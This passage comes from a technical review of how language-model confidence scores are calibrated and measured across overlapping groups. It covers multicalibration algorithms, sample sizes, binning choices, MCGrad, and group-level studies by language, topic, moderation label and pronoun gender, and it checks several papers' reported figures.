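The argument is needed only because groups overlap. If they were separate, the analyst could recalibrate each one on its own. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions are in Swahili, 100 on history and 100 on medicine, and the model gets 80 of those history questions and 50 of those medical questions right. The collection of groups is history, medicine and Swahili, and the threshold is 0.0005. If we ignore rounding, the algorithm makes four changes.

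| Group repaired | Answers affected | Old score | Accuracy and new score | Fall in Brier score | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 500 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.155 |
| Swahili | 100 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.146 |
| Medicine | 400 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.145 |
| Swahili | 100 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.144 |

The last change partly undoes the first. It removes 100 answers from the history cell at 0.9, and the remaining 400 are right 92.5% of the time. Correcting this 2.5-point gap would lower the Brier score by only 0.00025, so the algorithm leaves it. In a large collection of groups, correcting one group can disturb another many times, but each correction lowers the Brier score, so the algorithm can't return to an earlier set of predictions.

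Multicalibrating the scores doesn't change the language model or the confidence it states. A separate predictor takes that confidence and the question's topic and language, and returns a repaired score. Users benefit only if a product shows them the repaired score or acts on it. To test whether a model reports its own uncertainty accurately, an evaluator has to check the stated confidence, because the repaired score would look well calibrated even if the model stated 80% for every answer.

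### Groups outside the collection

The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. It doesn't cover intersections of those groups, such as question B in Derhake and colleagues' example, or narrower groups within a topic, such as the responses on which Fedorova and colleagues found a topic-calibrated predictor far too confident.

No one could list every group, either. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) observe in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that an analyst can nearly always construct a group on which an imperfect predictor fails, such as the set of all questions it gets wrong. Only a perfect predictor would be calibrated on that group. Fedorova and colleagues note that if every answer had its own group, a multicalibrated score would have to equal the true probability that the answer is correct. Multicalibration is useful between that extreme and a single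 pooled group, and the choice of groups determines how strong the guarantee is.

The repair program must also be able to identify which groups a new answer belongs to before anyone knows whether the answer is correct. This is usually possible for groups defined by topic or language, but not for "questions with an error in the answer key", although a later audit could examine that group.

### Marked answers for every group and score level

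The algorithm replaces a score with the accuracy observed in a sample, and a small sample gives a poor estimate. If a cell has ten answers and its score of 0.8 is already correct, the observed accuracy will still differ from 0.8 by nearly ten points on average. Replacing the score with that accuracy lowers the squared error in the cell by 0.016 on average on the ten answers used, and raises it by 0.016 on new answers. So a repair can lower the Brier score on the data used to make it, as proved for every step, and still make the scores worse.

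With 100 answers in a cell, the standard error is still four percentage points. If a group supplies 1% of all answers, spread evenly over ten score levels, getting 100 answers per cell requires 100,000 marked answers in total, unless the evaluator deliberately collects more from that group.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* determines how the number of samples required grows in the worst case. Let ε be the permitted error, measured by multiplying each group's share by its ECE and taking the largest result. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so its last column shows only how quickly the numbers grow.

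| Goal or method | Answers needed | With ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled calibration | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Multicalibration, methods from 2022 and 2023 | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 1.28 billion |

Pooled calibration takes relatively few answers because a predictor can ignore the questions and give every answer the overall accuracy as its score. Estimating that one average to within ε takes about 1/ε² answers. The proof for multicalibration uses about 1/ε types of question, each with a slightly higher chance of a right answer than the last, and a small set of groups that can reveal an error on any type. A multicalibrated predictor must therefore have learned the chance of a right answer for every type. Estimating each one to within ε takes about 1/ε² answers, so the total is about 1/ε³.

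The 1/ε³ rate has two drawbacks. The predictors that achieve it are randomized, so the same answer can get different scores on different occasions, which would be hard to explain to a user. Also, ε bounds a group's ECE multiplied by the group's share of the answers, so an ECE of at most 0.05 in a group with a tenth of the answers requires ε = 0.005, which makes 1/ε³ eight million.

If the collection of groups is fixed in advance, the number of answers required grows only as 1/ε², because the analyst can use the average within each set of answers that belong to exactly the same groups. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,023 such sets, which require about 400,000 answers at ε = 0.05. Ten separate topics produce only ten sets and require far fewer answers.

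Real evaluations are seldom as hard as the cases constructed in these proofs, and repairs have worked on a few thousand answers. But the proofs assume that new questions come from the same source as the marked ones. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not hold for prompts designed to defeat it.

### Rounding brings the bins back

If scores can take any value, most cells contain only one answer, leaving nothing to average, so most algorithms round scores to a grid. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), the preprint of the original paper, divides the scale into intervals of width λ. Once scores are calibrated on average in each interval, replacing all the scores in an interval with a single value adds at most λ to the tolerance.

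These intervals are bins, so errors within them can cancel. For the earlier model with confidences of 0.82 and 0.88, the errors cancel in an interval from 0.8 to 0.9, so the algorithm makes no repair. If the program then publishes 0.85 for all these answers, the guarantee holds, but the score no longer distinguishes the two kinds of answer. If it keeps publishing 0.82 and 0.88, both scores are still six points off. A finer grid separates the two scores but leaves fewer answers in each cell.

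In Detommaso and colleagues' version, the tolerance α determines the grid, so α = 0.01 gives 100 steps between 0 and 1. At that tolerance, the theorem limits the algorithm to fewer than 40,000 rounds. Rounding can also raise the Brier score, by up to about α under the bound.

They reduce the damage by repairing wider cells, which contain all of a group's answers with scores up to some value p, or all those with scores of at least p. If the average residual is zero for every cut-off p, the group is calibrated at every level, as long as accuracy varies continuously with the score. As with cumulative differences, this is because a curve that is zero everywhere also has zero slope everywhere. The cut-offs still come from a grid, but each repair uses many more answers.

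Rounding affects stated confidences least, since a model that uses about 20 values has already done most of the rounding. The repaired scores may need more values, because a stated 0.8 can be corrected to a different number in each combination of groups.

### Early tests on language model confidence

Detommaso and colleagues tested these methods on four open models that are now several generations old: StableBeluga-13B, Flan-T5-base, Bloomz-7b1 and Mistral-7B. For their main score, they asked the model whether an answer was true or false and compared the token probabilities of the two words, rather than using a stated confidence. They used six sets of questions, with 80% of the data for the repair and 20% for testing. The groups were either clusters of similar questions or categories that a language model assigned.

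The table gives Brier scores averaged over the four models. "Pooled repair" is the better of two methods that ignore groups. The "improved" group repair uses the wider cells described above and adjusts scores with a fitted curve instead of a constant. It stops when the Brier score on held-out data no longer falls or when the chosen cell is too small.

| Questions | No repair | Pooled repair | Basic group repair | Improved group repair | Multiaccuracy regression |
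|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.242 | 0.243 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 | 0.224 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.235 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 | 0.205 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.198 |

The basic algorithm did worse than pooled repair on all six sets, although in theory it should lower the Brier score at almost every step. Detommaso and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The improved version did better, but most of the benefit came from recalibration itself. The best group-based method beat the best pooled one by at most about 0.004.

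Multicalibration is used to improve calibration in particular groups, and an average over all answers can hide larger gains there. The improved group repair had a lower squared calibration error than the pooled curve in all 16 MMLU topics, though the difference was usually small. In law, the error was 0.126 without repair, 0.0096 with the pooled curve and 0.0085 with the group repair. On security questions, the corresponding errors were 0.149, 0.038 and 0.024. On miscellaneous questions, both repairs slightly increased the error.

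Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, found a much bigger difference between pooled and group repair. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people. They then split each biography into separate claims and used a language model to check them. They formed 77 overlapping groups from attributes such as sex and from pairs of attributes. The table shows squared calibration error for Llama 2 with two kinds of score. Self-consistency is the share of additional biographies by the same model that contain the claim. Platt scaling is a pooled repair that fits a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers.

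| Score | Repair | All claims | Worst of 77 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | None | 0.323 | 0.423 |
| Self-consistency | Platt scaling | 0.00022 | 0.058 |
| Self-consistency | Multiaccuracy regression | 0.00015 | 0.0063 |
| Token-based rating | None | 0.016 | 0.066 |
| Token-based rating | Platt scaling | 0.00013 | 0.067 |
| Token-based rating | Multiaccuracy regression | 0.00023 | 0.0073 |

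Liu and Wu report that, after Platt scaling of the self-consistency scores, the worst group's squared error was about 263 times the pooled squared error. Taking square roots gives a typical gap of about 24 points in the worst group and 1.5 points overall, a factor of 16. Choosing the largest of 77 estimates also inflates the ratio, but noise can explain little of it, because the regression that used group membership cut the worst group's error by nine tenths on the same kind of test data.

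The token-based ratings are the clearest case of a misleading pooled figure, because Platt scaling lowered their pooled error by more than 99% but left the worst group's error unchanged. Liu and Wu call this score "verbalized confidence", but it is an average of the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by their token probabilities, rather than a confidence the model states. They switched to it after asking for numbers in the text and finding them unreliable.

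The basic algorithm also did well here, reducing the worst group's error to 0.015 for self-consistency. Each biography contains many claims, so the algorithm probably had more answers per cell than in the tests by Detommaso and colleagues. But in both studies the multiaccuracy regression, which doesn't guarantee calibration at each score, was at least as good as the basic algorithm in nearly every comparison. When data are limited, an accurate average for each group can be more useful than a noisy correction for each group and level.

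Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so the sizes of the errors are weak evidence about current models. The method doesn't depend on the model, and Fedorova and colleagues have since extended it to groups based on a model's written reasoning.

### When ordinary recalibration is enough

Hansen and colleagues asked how often the group repair is needed. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets covering subjects such as income and credit, and 1,700 times on image and language data. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, and they judged each model by its worst group.

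On tabular data, models that were calibrated overall were usually close to calibrated within groups too, and multicalibration improved them little. On a medical survey dataset, the original algorithm made a small neural network worse, raising its worst-group SmoothECE from 0.086 to 0.104 and lowering its accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. Multicalibration did help badly calibrated models, but isotonic regression, a pooled method with nothing to tune, often helped nearly as much. For a naive Bayes classifier on the same dataset, the original algorithm reduced worst-group SmoothECE from 0.287 to 0.104, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.122.

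The results for images and language were more favorable. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects tumors in tissue images. For a ResNet that classified product reviews, it reduced the error from 0.094 to 0.047, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.078. But for DistilBERT, a small language model that classified toxic comments, isotonic regression did better, with an error of 0.032 compared with 0.043 for the original algorithm.

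Some conclusions depended on how calibration was measured. For decision trees on the medical data, a newer multicalibration algorithm seemed to reduce the worst-group error from 0.261 to 0.156 when Hansen and colleagues measured it with ten equal-width bins, but only from 0.166 to 0.155 when they used SmoothECE. On datasets with more than 100,000 examples, the two measures nearly always agreed about which model was better.

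One likely reason these classifiers do well without repair is that they learn by minimizing a loss on the outcomes they predict. If a model can identify a group, a persistent error on that group raises the loss, and training tends to remove it. This reasoning applies to a language model's stated confidence only if its developers trained the stated number against correctness. Otherwise, the finding that good classifiers rarely need repair is weak evidence about stated confidence.

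Hansen and colleagues had to take the data for the repair from the training set. On one mortgage dataset, the worst-group error was lowest when they reserved 40% of the data for the repair, but accuracy was about two points higher when they reserved 10%, the best share for accuracy. An evaluator repairing the scores of a finished language model loses no training data but has to pay for marking the answers. The algorithms also have several settings to tune, which uses up more marked answers.

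### Features instead of listed groups

With MCGrad, the analyst doesn't have to list the groups. The analyst supplies features, such as age and country, and the algorithm looks for the groups in which the scores are wrong. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Meta uses in its own systems.

MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. Each tree sorts cases by a few yes-or-no conditions. MCGrad includes the current score as an additional feature, so a branch can pick out, for example, cases from one country with scores above 0.7. Such a branch combines a group with a range of scores, and training sets the limits of that range from the data instead of using a fixed grid.

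Correcting the scores moves some cases into different ranges, so one round may create new errors. MCGrad therefore repeats the process on the corrected scores, up to 35 times in the experiments. It stops when another round would raise the prediction error on held-out data. If even the first round would raise that error, it returns the original scores. The argument that the result is multicalibrated assumes that the scores settle after enough rounds.

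Tax and colleagues compared the methods on 11 tabular datasets, starting from a logistic regression on each. They measured the largest noise-scaled Kuiper statistic over many groups formed from the features. MCGrad reduced it by 56.1% on average, isotonic regression by 9.6% and the original multicalibration algorithm by 1.4%. On a short list of groups chosen beforehand, MCGrad achieved a 54% reduction, and a competing method that was given the groups achieved 51%. MCGrad's main advantage is therefore on groups that haven't been specified in advance. It is also fast, since its running time doesn't grow with the number of groups.

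These results seem to conflict with those of Hansen and colleagues, who found logistic regression already close to multicalibrated. The datasets and the measure explain much of the difference. Because the noise-scaled statistic grows with sample size, the same miscalibration gives a value 17 times larger with 3.2 million cases than with 11,000. On the medical survey data, the smallest dataset, which both studies used, Tax and colleagues also found little evidence of miscalibration and reduced it by only 2.8%.

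Meta also tested MCGrad on models in use, where it significantly outperformed Platt scaling in 24 of 27 live comparisons. In a separate test on 120 models, MCGrad improved the ECE for 86% of them, with a median reduction of 54%. All of these models were classifiers, and none of the scores was a confidence stated by a language model.

Some models got worse despite early stopping, which was meant to prevent this. The ECE rose by at least 7.6% for a tenth of the 120 models, and by at least 26% for a tenth of the 65 models in a later test. Tax and colleagues investigated some of the cases in which performance fell and traced most of them to mistakes in how engineers had specified the data, such as drawing training and test sets from different populations. An evaluator who fits a repair on benchmark questions and then applies it to users' questions takes the same risk.

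## Does the choice of bins change findings about language models?

Researchers have seldom checked whether a difference in calibration between groups depends on the bins they used. When they have, the main finding has stayed the same. The kind of confidence and the definition of the groups mattered more than the bins. In one study, the ECE calculation appears to be faulty.

### English and other languages

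The widest check compares calibration across languages. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models on four-option exam questions in 15 languages, with 1,000 questions per language. The confidence score was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option letter. With ten equal-width bins, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other 14 languages. They then varied the number of bins for this model and for Aya, a model built for many languages.

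| Bins | Llama, English | Llama, other languages | Aya, English | Aya, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2% | 17.9% | 19.9% | 25.9% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 20.7% | 26.8% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 23.3% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| 20 | 5.6% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 28.3% |
| 25 | 6.1% | 23.1% | 21.3% | 28.3% |

English has lower error in every row, by 15 to 19 points for Llama and 6 to 7 for Aya. The ratio between the errors is less stable. Llama's error in other languages is 5.6 times its English error with five bins and 3.8 times with 25, because the English error nearly doubles. Most of that rise is probably noise, since 1,000 calibrated answers with similar confidences would have an expected ECE of up to about 2.5% with five bins and 5.6% with 25.

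The check did not include the models for which the choice of bins was most likely to change the finding. Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 12.1% in English and 13.7% in the other languages, while Olmo-3-7B was slightly worse in English, at 28.7% against 27.2% in the other languages. The 95% confidence intervals for English and the other languages overlap for both models and for Phi-4.

Changing the bins also can't reveal a mistake in the rest of the calculation, and the Chinese result for Llama suggests that there is one. Llama got 23.1% of the Chinese questions right, with a mean confidence of 22.2% on its right answers and 23.6% on its wrong ones. ECE can never exceed the average of |y − p|, which here is

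0.231 × 0.778 + 0.769 × 0.236 = 0.361.

The published ECE is 41.9%. Several entries for Mistral and DeepSeek are also impossible, because the squared ECE exceeds the Brier score. One possible cause is averaging the bins with equal weight, so a handful of high-confidence answers count as much as hundreds of low-confidence ones.

The contrast between English and the other languages is smaller when confidence and accuracy are compared without bins. Llama's mean confidence was 2.5 points below its accuracy in English, and the two differed by an average of 7.0 points in the other languages. The difference was smaller than in English for Chinese, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in such averages, so the true calibration error may be well above 7.0 points, but 23.1% is not a reliable estimate of it.

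The same paper's results on Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants with 400 questions sampled from each, are consistent with the Brier scores. Llama's ECE was 4.0% in English and 10.9% on average. Khmer, Burmese, Armenian and Georgian each had an ECE above 60% and an accuracy of 4% or less, while guessing would give 25%. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration when accuracy is at or below chance. Excluding these four variants lowers the average ECE to 9.0%.

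Fifteen variants had a lower ECE than English, among them Lao at 2.1% and Ganda at 2.5%. In most of the fifteen, accuracy was between 30% and 40% and the model's confidence was similarly low, which shows that a model can perform poorly in a language without being overconfident in it. An ECE of 2% or 3% from 400 answers is about what chance would produce, so these results don't show that the model is better calibrated in Lao than in English.

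Changing the kind of confidence affected the comparison far more than changing the bins. Llama answered 250 school mathematics problems from MGSM in each of eight languages, and Zhou and colleagues computed four scores for the same answers.

| Score | ECE, English | ECE, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability (geometric mean) | 18.9% | 42.9% |
| Lead of the likeliest token over the next | 15.9% | 41.1% |
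| Rating from 1 to 9 | 12.8% | 23.8% |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 11.0% | 12.6% |

The gap in ECE between English and the other languages is about 25 points with one confidence score and under two with another. Zhou and colleagues discount the last row because they suspect that the follow-up question, which was in English, made the model respond alike whatever the language of the problem. But accuracy was 65.6% in English and 14.0% in Bengali, while the ECE was 11.0% and 12.2%. If they used the standard formula here, mean confidence must have been at least 54% in English and at most 27% in Bengali. The confidence score therefore fell along with accuracy, as a calibrated score should.

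The rating is the closest of the four to stated confidence, but it too is a probability-weighted average that a user would never see.

### When the right answer defines the group

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose open language models as content moderators. The models decided whether to flag about 1,400 items from seven public test sets, half harmful and half benign. The main confidence score was the probability of the chosen option. Replacing ten equal-width bins with ten equal-mass bins changed no model's pooled ECE by more than 0.003 and did not change the order of the models.

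Hu also computed ECE separately for harmful and benign items. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, a difference too large for any choice of bins to remove. This looks like an extreme case of miscalibration within a group, but the model cannot adjust its confidence to the group because its task is to decide which group each item belongs to.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can show such a gap. Suppose a moderation model cannot distinguish between 1,000 posts, 800 of which are harmful, and flags them all as harmful with a confidence of 0.8. It is right 80% of the time, so its confidence matches its overall accuracy. But because it is right about every harmful post and wrong about every benign one, its ECE is 0.2 on the harmful posts and 0.8 on the benign posts.

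More generally, suppose that at confidence c a calibrated moderator flags F posts and passes P posts. Then cF of the flagged posts are harmful, and so are (1 − c)P of the passed ones. Among harmful posts at this confidence, its accuracy is

cF / ( cF + (1 − c)P ).

For any c below 1, this equals c only if F = P. A calibrated moderator therefore looks calibrated on harmful posts only if it flags as many posts as it passes at each confidence level. The split mainly measures how lopsided the decisions are, which false alarm and miss rates show more directly. Llama flagged 92% of the harmful items and 85% of the benign ones.

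Llama is still miscalibrated, with a pooled ECE of 0.368. It is fairer to locate the miscalibration by grouping items by the model's decision, which is available to both the model and the user. Half the items were harmful, so Hu's error rates imply that about 52% of the items Llama flagged were harmful. Its average confidence was about 0.9, so it was overconfident by nearly 40 percentage points on flagged items. When it passed an item, it was right about 66% of the time. For OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful items, the corresponding accuracies were 82% for flagged items and 63% for passed ones.

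The same problem can reverse a finding about gender. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) compared the probabilities that six open models gave to a male and a female pronoun in the same sentence. An answer counted as correct if the model preferred the pronoun that annotators had marked as fitting the stereotype. Calibration here means that the model's confidence matches how often it agrees with people's stereotypes, rather than how often it is factually correct.

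WinoBias tests for gender stereotypes about occupations. The table gives the ECE for each group when answers on 771 of its sentences are split by the model's preferred pronoun and then by the annotators' label.

| Model | Model preferred male | Model preferred female | Labeled male | Labeled female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.206 | 0.508 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.179 | 0.249 | 0.197 | 0.559 |
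| Gemma-2-9B | 0.438 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.895 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.121 | 0.130 | 0.596 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.215 | 0.502 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.255 | 0.182 | 0.158 | 0.606 |

All six models are less well calibrated on female pronouns when examples are grouped by label, but four of the six are worse on male pronouns when examples are grouped by the pronoun the model predicts. Sabir and colleagues conclude from the grouping by label that most models are less well calibrated for female pronouns, but that conclusion depends on labels that were unavailable to the models.

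Gemma's results show how the reversal arises. Its choices matched the annotators' labels on 51% of the sentences, and it chose the male pronoun almost every time, with a confidence of about 0.94. It was therefore nearly always right when the label was male, which kept the error small, and nearly always wrong when the label was female, which made the error close to its confidence.

Gemma's ECE of 0.156 for preferred female pronouns is also weak evidence, in this case because the group is small. With fixed bins, a pooled ECE cannot exceed the size-weighted average of the groups' ECEs. Gemma's pooled ECE was 0.429, so the female group can contain at most about 27 of the 771 sentences. Chance alone could produce an ECE of about 0.15 in a group that small.

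Sabir and colleagues also redrew the WinoBias reliability diagrams with equal-mass bins and found very similar results. Those diagrams pool the two genders, so they can show whether a model is miscalibrated overall but not whether its calibration is worse for one gender.

The model's own decision is thus as fair a basis for groups as topic or language, but the correct option is not.

### Topics measured with and without bins

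Dropping the bins is a stronger test than changing their number. *Calibrating LLM Judges* reports both ECE and the Kuiper statistic, which uses no bins, for eight language models that judged which of two responses was better. The judgments cover graduate-level science, instruction following, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, with roughly 2,000 comparisons in each area. One of the scores evaluated is the judge's stated confidence, so the paper is a rare case where the calibration of stated confidence is measured by group both with and without bins.

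Large differences between topics are nearly the same size whether measured by the Kuiper statistic or the ECE. For Qwen 32B, the Kuiper statistic was 0.228 on coding and 0.034 on mathematics, and the ECE was 0.233 and 0.036. For six of the eight judges, the two measures rank all five topics in the same order.

For each of the other two judges, the Kuiper statistic and ECE rank one pair of topics differently. Llama 70B looks slightly worse calibrated on science than on mathematics by the Kuiper statistic (0.143 and 0.135) and very slightly better by ECE (0.1365 and 0.1374). With 2,000 answers at confidence near 0.8, the noise scale σ is about 0.009, so neither result is strong evidence of a real difference between the topics.

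Disagreements between ECE and the Kuiper statistic are more common when the errors are small. The paper's own method, a probe (a separate predictor that uses the judge's internal activations), reduced most of the errors to a few points. On the probe's scores, the two measures rank the topics differently for four of the eight judges. For a Llama 70B model trained to judge, coding has the largest ECE of the five topics (0.055) but the second-smallest Kuiper statistic (0.032).

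The best method also depended on the measure. The table shows scores for the judge GPT-OSS-20B on JudgeBench, a separate set of 620 comparisons.

| Score | Kuiper statistic | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.128 | 0.127 |
| Share of ten runs that agree with the majority | 0.074 | 0.100 |
| Probe | 0.060 | 0.126 |

The probe is the best of the three by the Kuiper statistic, but barely better than stated confidence by ECE. The choice of metric therefore changes how well the paper's main proposal appears to work.

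The paper's Kuiper statistic gives confident judgments extra weight, so bins are not the only possible cause. Separating the two effects would require computing the unweighted statistic on the same answers. The paper presents the Kuiper statistic as preferable because it is more stable, but reports no test of that. It reports near-zero variation across three divisions of the data for all its results, which doesn't show that either measure is more stable.

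### Stated confidence by subject and by persona

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to state their confidence on physics, chemistry and biology questions at three levels of difficulty. They always used ten bins to calculate ECE. GPT-4o's ECE rose from 2.9% in high-school biology, where it got 94.8% right, to 48.5% in expert chemistry, where it got 35.0% right. GPT-4o was overconfident in expert chemistry at nearly every confidence level, so different bins would barely change the 48.5% figure.

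A mistake had more effect on the paper's headline result. Xu and colleagues propose asking a model how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, separately from asking for the answers. They report that this reduced GPT-4o's average ECE by 58.4% compared with asking for an answer and a confidence together. But the values for GPT-4o and Claude 3 are swapped in the column of averages. GPT-4o's nine entries average 23.2% when the two are asked for together and 13.2% with the proposed method, a reduction of 43%.

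They also told the models to play people of different genders, races and ages, and compared mean confidence with accuracy, which needs no bins. Llama and Claude were more underconfident when playing a woman than a man, though their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o's results were nearly the same for every persona. Because the model plays these personas itself, the experiment doesn't test whether it states different confidence when a woman asks it a question.

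### How large a difference has to be

The choice of bins should matter little for differences of tens of points between large groups, and the published evidence supports this well. Llama's difference between English and other languages appeared with every number of bins, and Qwen's difference between coding and mathematics remained when bins were not used. The choice should matter a great deal for differences of a few points between small groups. Aya's smaller difference of 6 to 7 points also held up, but it was averaged over 14 languages with 1,000 answers each, which helped.

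Sabir and colleagues show that sample size does little to distort a large error. They drew 100 random subsets of each of several sizes from DeepSeek-8B's WinoBias answers. The model's ECE on the full set was 0.240.

| Sentences in subset | Mean ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

Even with 50 sentences, the average estimate is only about two points too high. The spread of the estimates is the bigger problem when comparing groups. If the estimates for two separate groups of 100 sentences each have a standard deviation of 0.026, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.036, so a five-point gap would not be unusual.

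The best evidence that the number of bins can change which group looks worse calibrated is a calculation. Suppose one group has 100 calibrated answers with confidences near 0.8, and another has 1,000 answers that are overconfident by five points. With two equal-mass bins, the expected ECE is about 0.045 for the small group and 0.050 for the large one, which correctly ranks the large group as worse. With three bins, the small group's figure rises to 0.055 and the order reverses. With ten bins, the figures are about 0.10 for the small group and 0.055 for the large one.

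None of these studies varied the bins when measuring a small difference between small groups on real answers. The probe results come closest, but they change the weighting as well as the bins. There is also a hint in *Safety-Flag*, where Hu tested smaller samples. The models' ranking by F1, a measure of decision quality, had settled by about 100 items per test set, but their ranking by ECE needed about 150 to come close to its final order. Both halves of the hypothesis are therefore probably right, but only the first has much direct evidence from language models.

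There is even less evidence about stated confidence. Of these five studies, only *Calibrating LLM Judges* reports stated confidence by group under two different measures, and its groups are topics. Hu recorded stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, and it was better calibrated than token probability for all six models. Using stated confidence also moved Qwen2.5-7B from the fourth-lowest ECE to the second-lowest. But Hu published results with other bins, and results split into harmful and benign items, only for token probabilities.

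None of these studies recorded who was asking the questions. The closest feature to a user characteristic is the language of the question, and the gender results concern pronouns in the test sentences. Most of the models are small open ones released in 2024 or 2025. These studies don't test whether a current model's stated confidence is equally reliable for different kinds of user, or whether the answer would depend on the choice of bins.

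## Comparing many groups of unequal size

An evaluation may cover 50 topics or languages, with 10,000 answers in some groups and 100 in others. When groups differ in size, the largest measured miscalibration usually comes from one of the smallest groups, whether or not the model is miscalibrated there. The worst group's value is therefore an unreliable summary of miscalibration across groups.

Suppose a model whose confidences are all near 0.8 is overconfident by five percentage points on 10,000 English answers and perfectly calibrated in 20 other languages, with 100 answers each. The Kuiper statistic, which is the range of the cumulative difference, is about 0.05 for English. In each of the other languages, chance alone produces a value of up to 0.064 on average, and the largest of the 20 values is typically about 0.10. An evaluator who ranks the languages by this statistic will almost certainly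 rank a perfectly calibrated language as the worst.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same upward bias in every summary of group differences they examined, including the largest deviation from the average. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, and the overestimate grew as the groups became smaller. Accuracy could therefore appear to vary more by language than by age only because an analyst split the data into 40 languages but 15 age groups. On real census data, ordinary intervals indicated that a classifier's true positive rate differed between racial groups and between age groups. After a correction for noise, the data were consistent with no difference.

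### Dividing each group's error by its noise

Guy and colleagues compare each group's Kuiper statistic with the noise scale of that group. Let Dₖ be the Kuiper statistic of group k and σₖ its noise scale, and let k = 0 stand for the full population. Their metric is

M = max ( Dₖ · σ₀ / σₖ ), over k = 0, 1, …, ℓ.

Dividing by σₖ makes groups of different sizes comparable, because the resulting ratio averages about 1.6 for a calibrated group whether it has 1,000 answers or 10,000. Multiplying by σ₀ returns the result to the scale of the pooled Kuiper statistic. The full population counts as a group with a weight of 1, so M is never smaller than D₀.

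If confidences are similar across groups, σ₀/σₖ is close to the square root of the group's share of the answers. In the example, English then contributes 0.046 to the maximum and the worst of the other languages about 0.01, so English correctly comes first. Guy and colleagues take this weighting from *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023), whose guarantees scale with the square root of group size. Those guarantees concern what a learning algorithm can achieve, so they make the weighting a natural choice but don't determine how much an error in a small group should matter.

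The weight also depends on the confidences. If every stated confidence in a small group is 100%, σₖ is zero, which can make M infinite, so an evaluator should report such groups separately.

Guy and colleagues tested the metric on their predictions of tablet ownership in 134,094 Californian households. A program formed up to 1,000 groups of at least ten households from features such as county, household size and internet access. They recalibrated the predictions with isotonic regression, which does not use group membership.

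| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Kuiper statistic, all households | 0.05665 | 0.00374 |
| M, with the noise correction | 0.05665 | 0.01738 |
| Largest Kuiper statistic, without the correction | 0.4069 | 0.5347 |
| Average for that worst group if calibrated | 0.2041 | 0.1862 |

M fell by more than two thirds, while the uncorrected maximum rose by almost a third. The noise scale implies that the group that produced the 0.5347 carried no more information than 18 equally weighted households. Both uncorrected values are two to three times the average for a calibrated group of that size, roughly what chance would produce in the worst of 1,000 such groups.

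Guy and colleagues found the same pattern in 72 further comparisons and call the uncorrected maximum "completely useless". All their tests used household survey data or records of donors to a US veterans' organization, not data from language models. Noise affects the statistics for language models in the same way, but groups of ten are an extreme case. If every group had at least 1,000 answers with confidences near 0.8, noise would add only about 0.02 to each statistic, and the uncorrected maximum would still reveal an error of 20 points.

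### Small groups that are badly served

The weighting can also hide a serious error. In the table below, a model states a confidence of 0.8 for each of 10,000 answers, including those in three small language groups. The last column is each group's Kuiper statistic multiplied by σ₀/σₖ.

| Group | Answers | Correct | Average residual | 95% interval | Contribution to M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 10,000 | 7,600 | −0.04 | −0.048 to −0.032 | 0.040 |
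| Swahili | 100 | 50 | −0.30 | −0.40 to −0.20 | 0.030 |
| Tamil | 400 | 312 | −0.02 | −0.06 to 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Icelandic | 20 | 14 | −0.10 | −0.30 to 0.10 | 0.004 |

M is 0.04, the pooled value, even though the model is wrong half the time in Swahili. M would still be 0.04 if the model were perfectly calibrated in Swahili and the pooled error stayed the same. The same thing happened in the California data, where M before the repair equaled the pooled statistic and gave no information about any smaller group.

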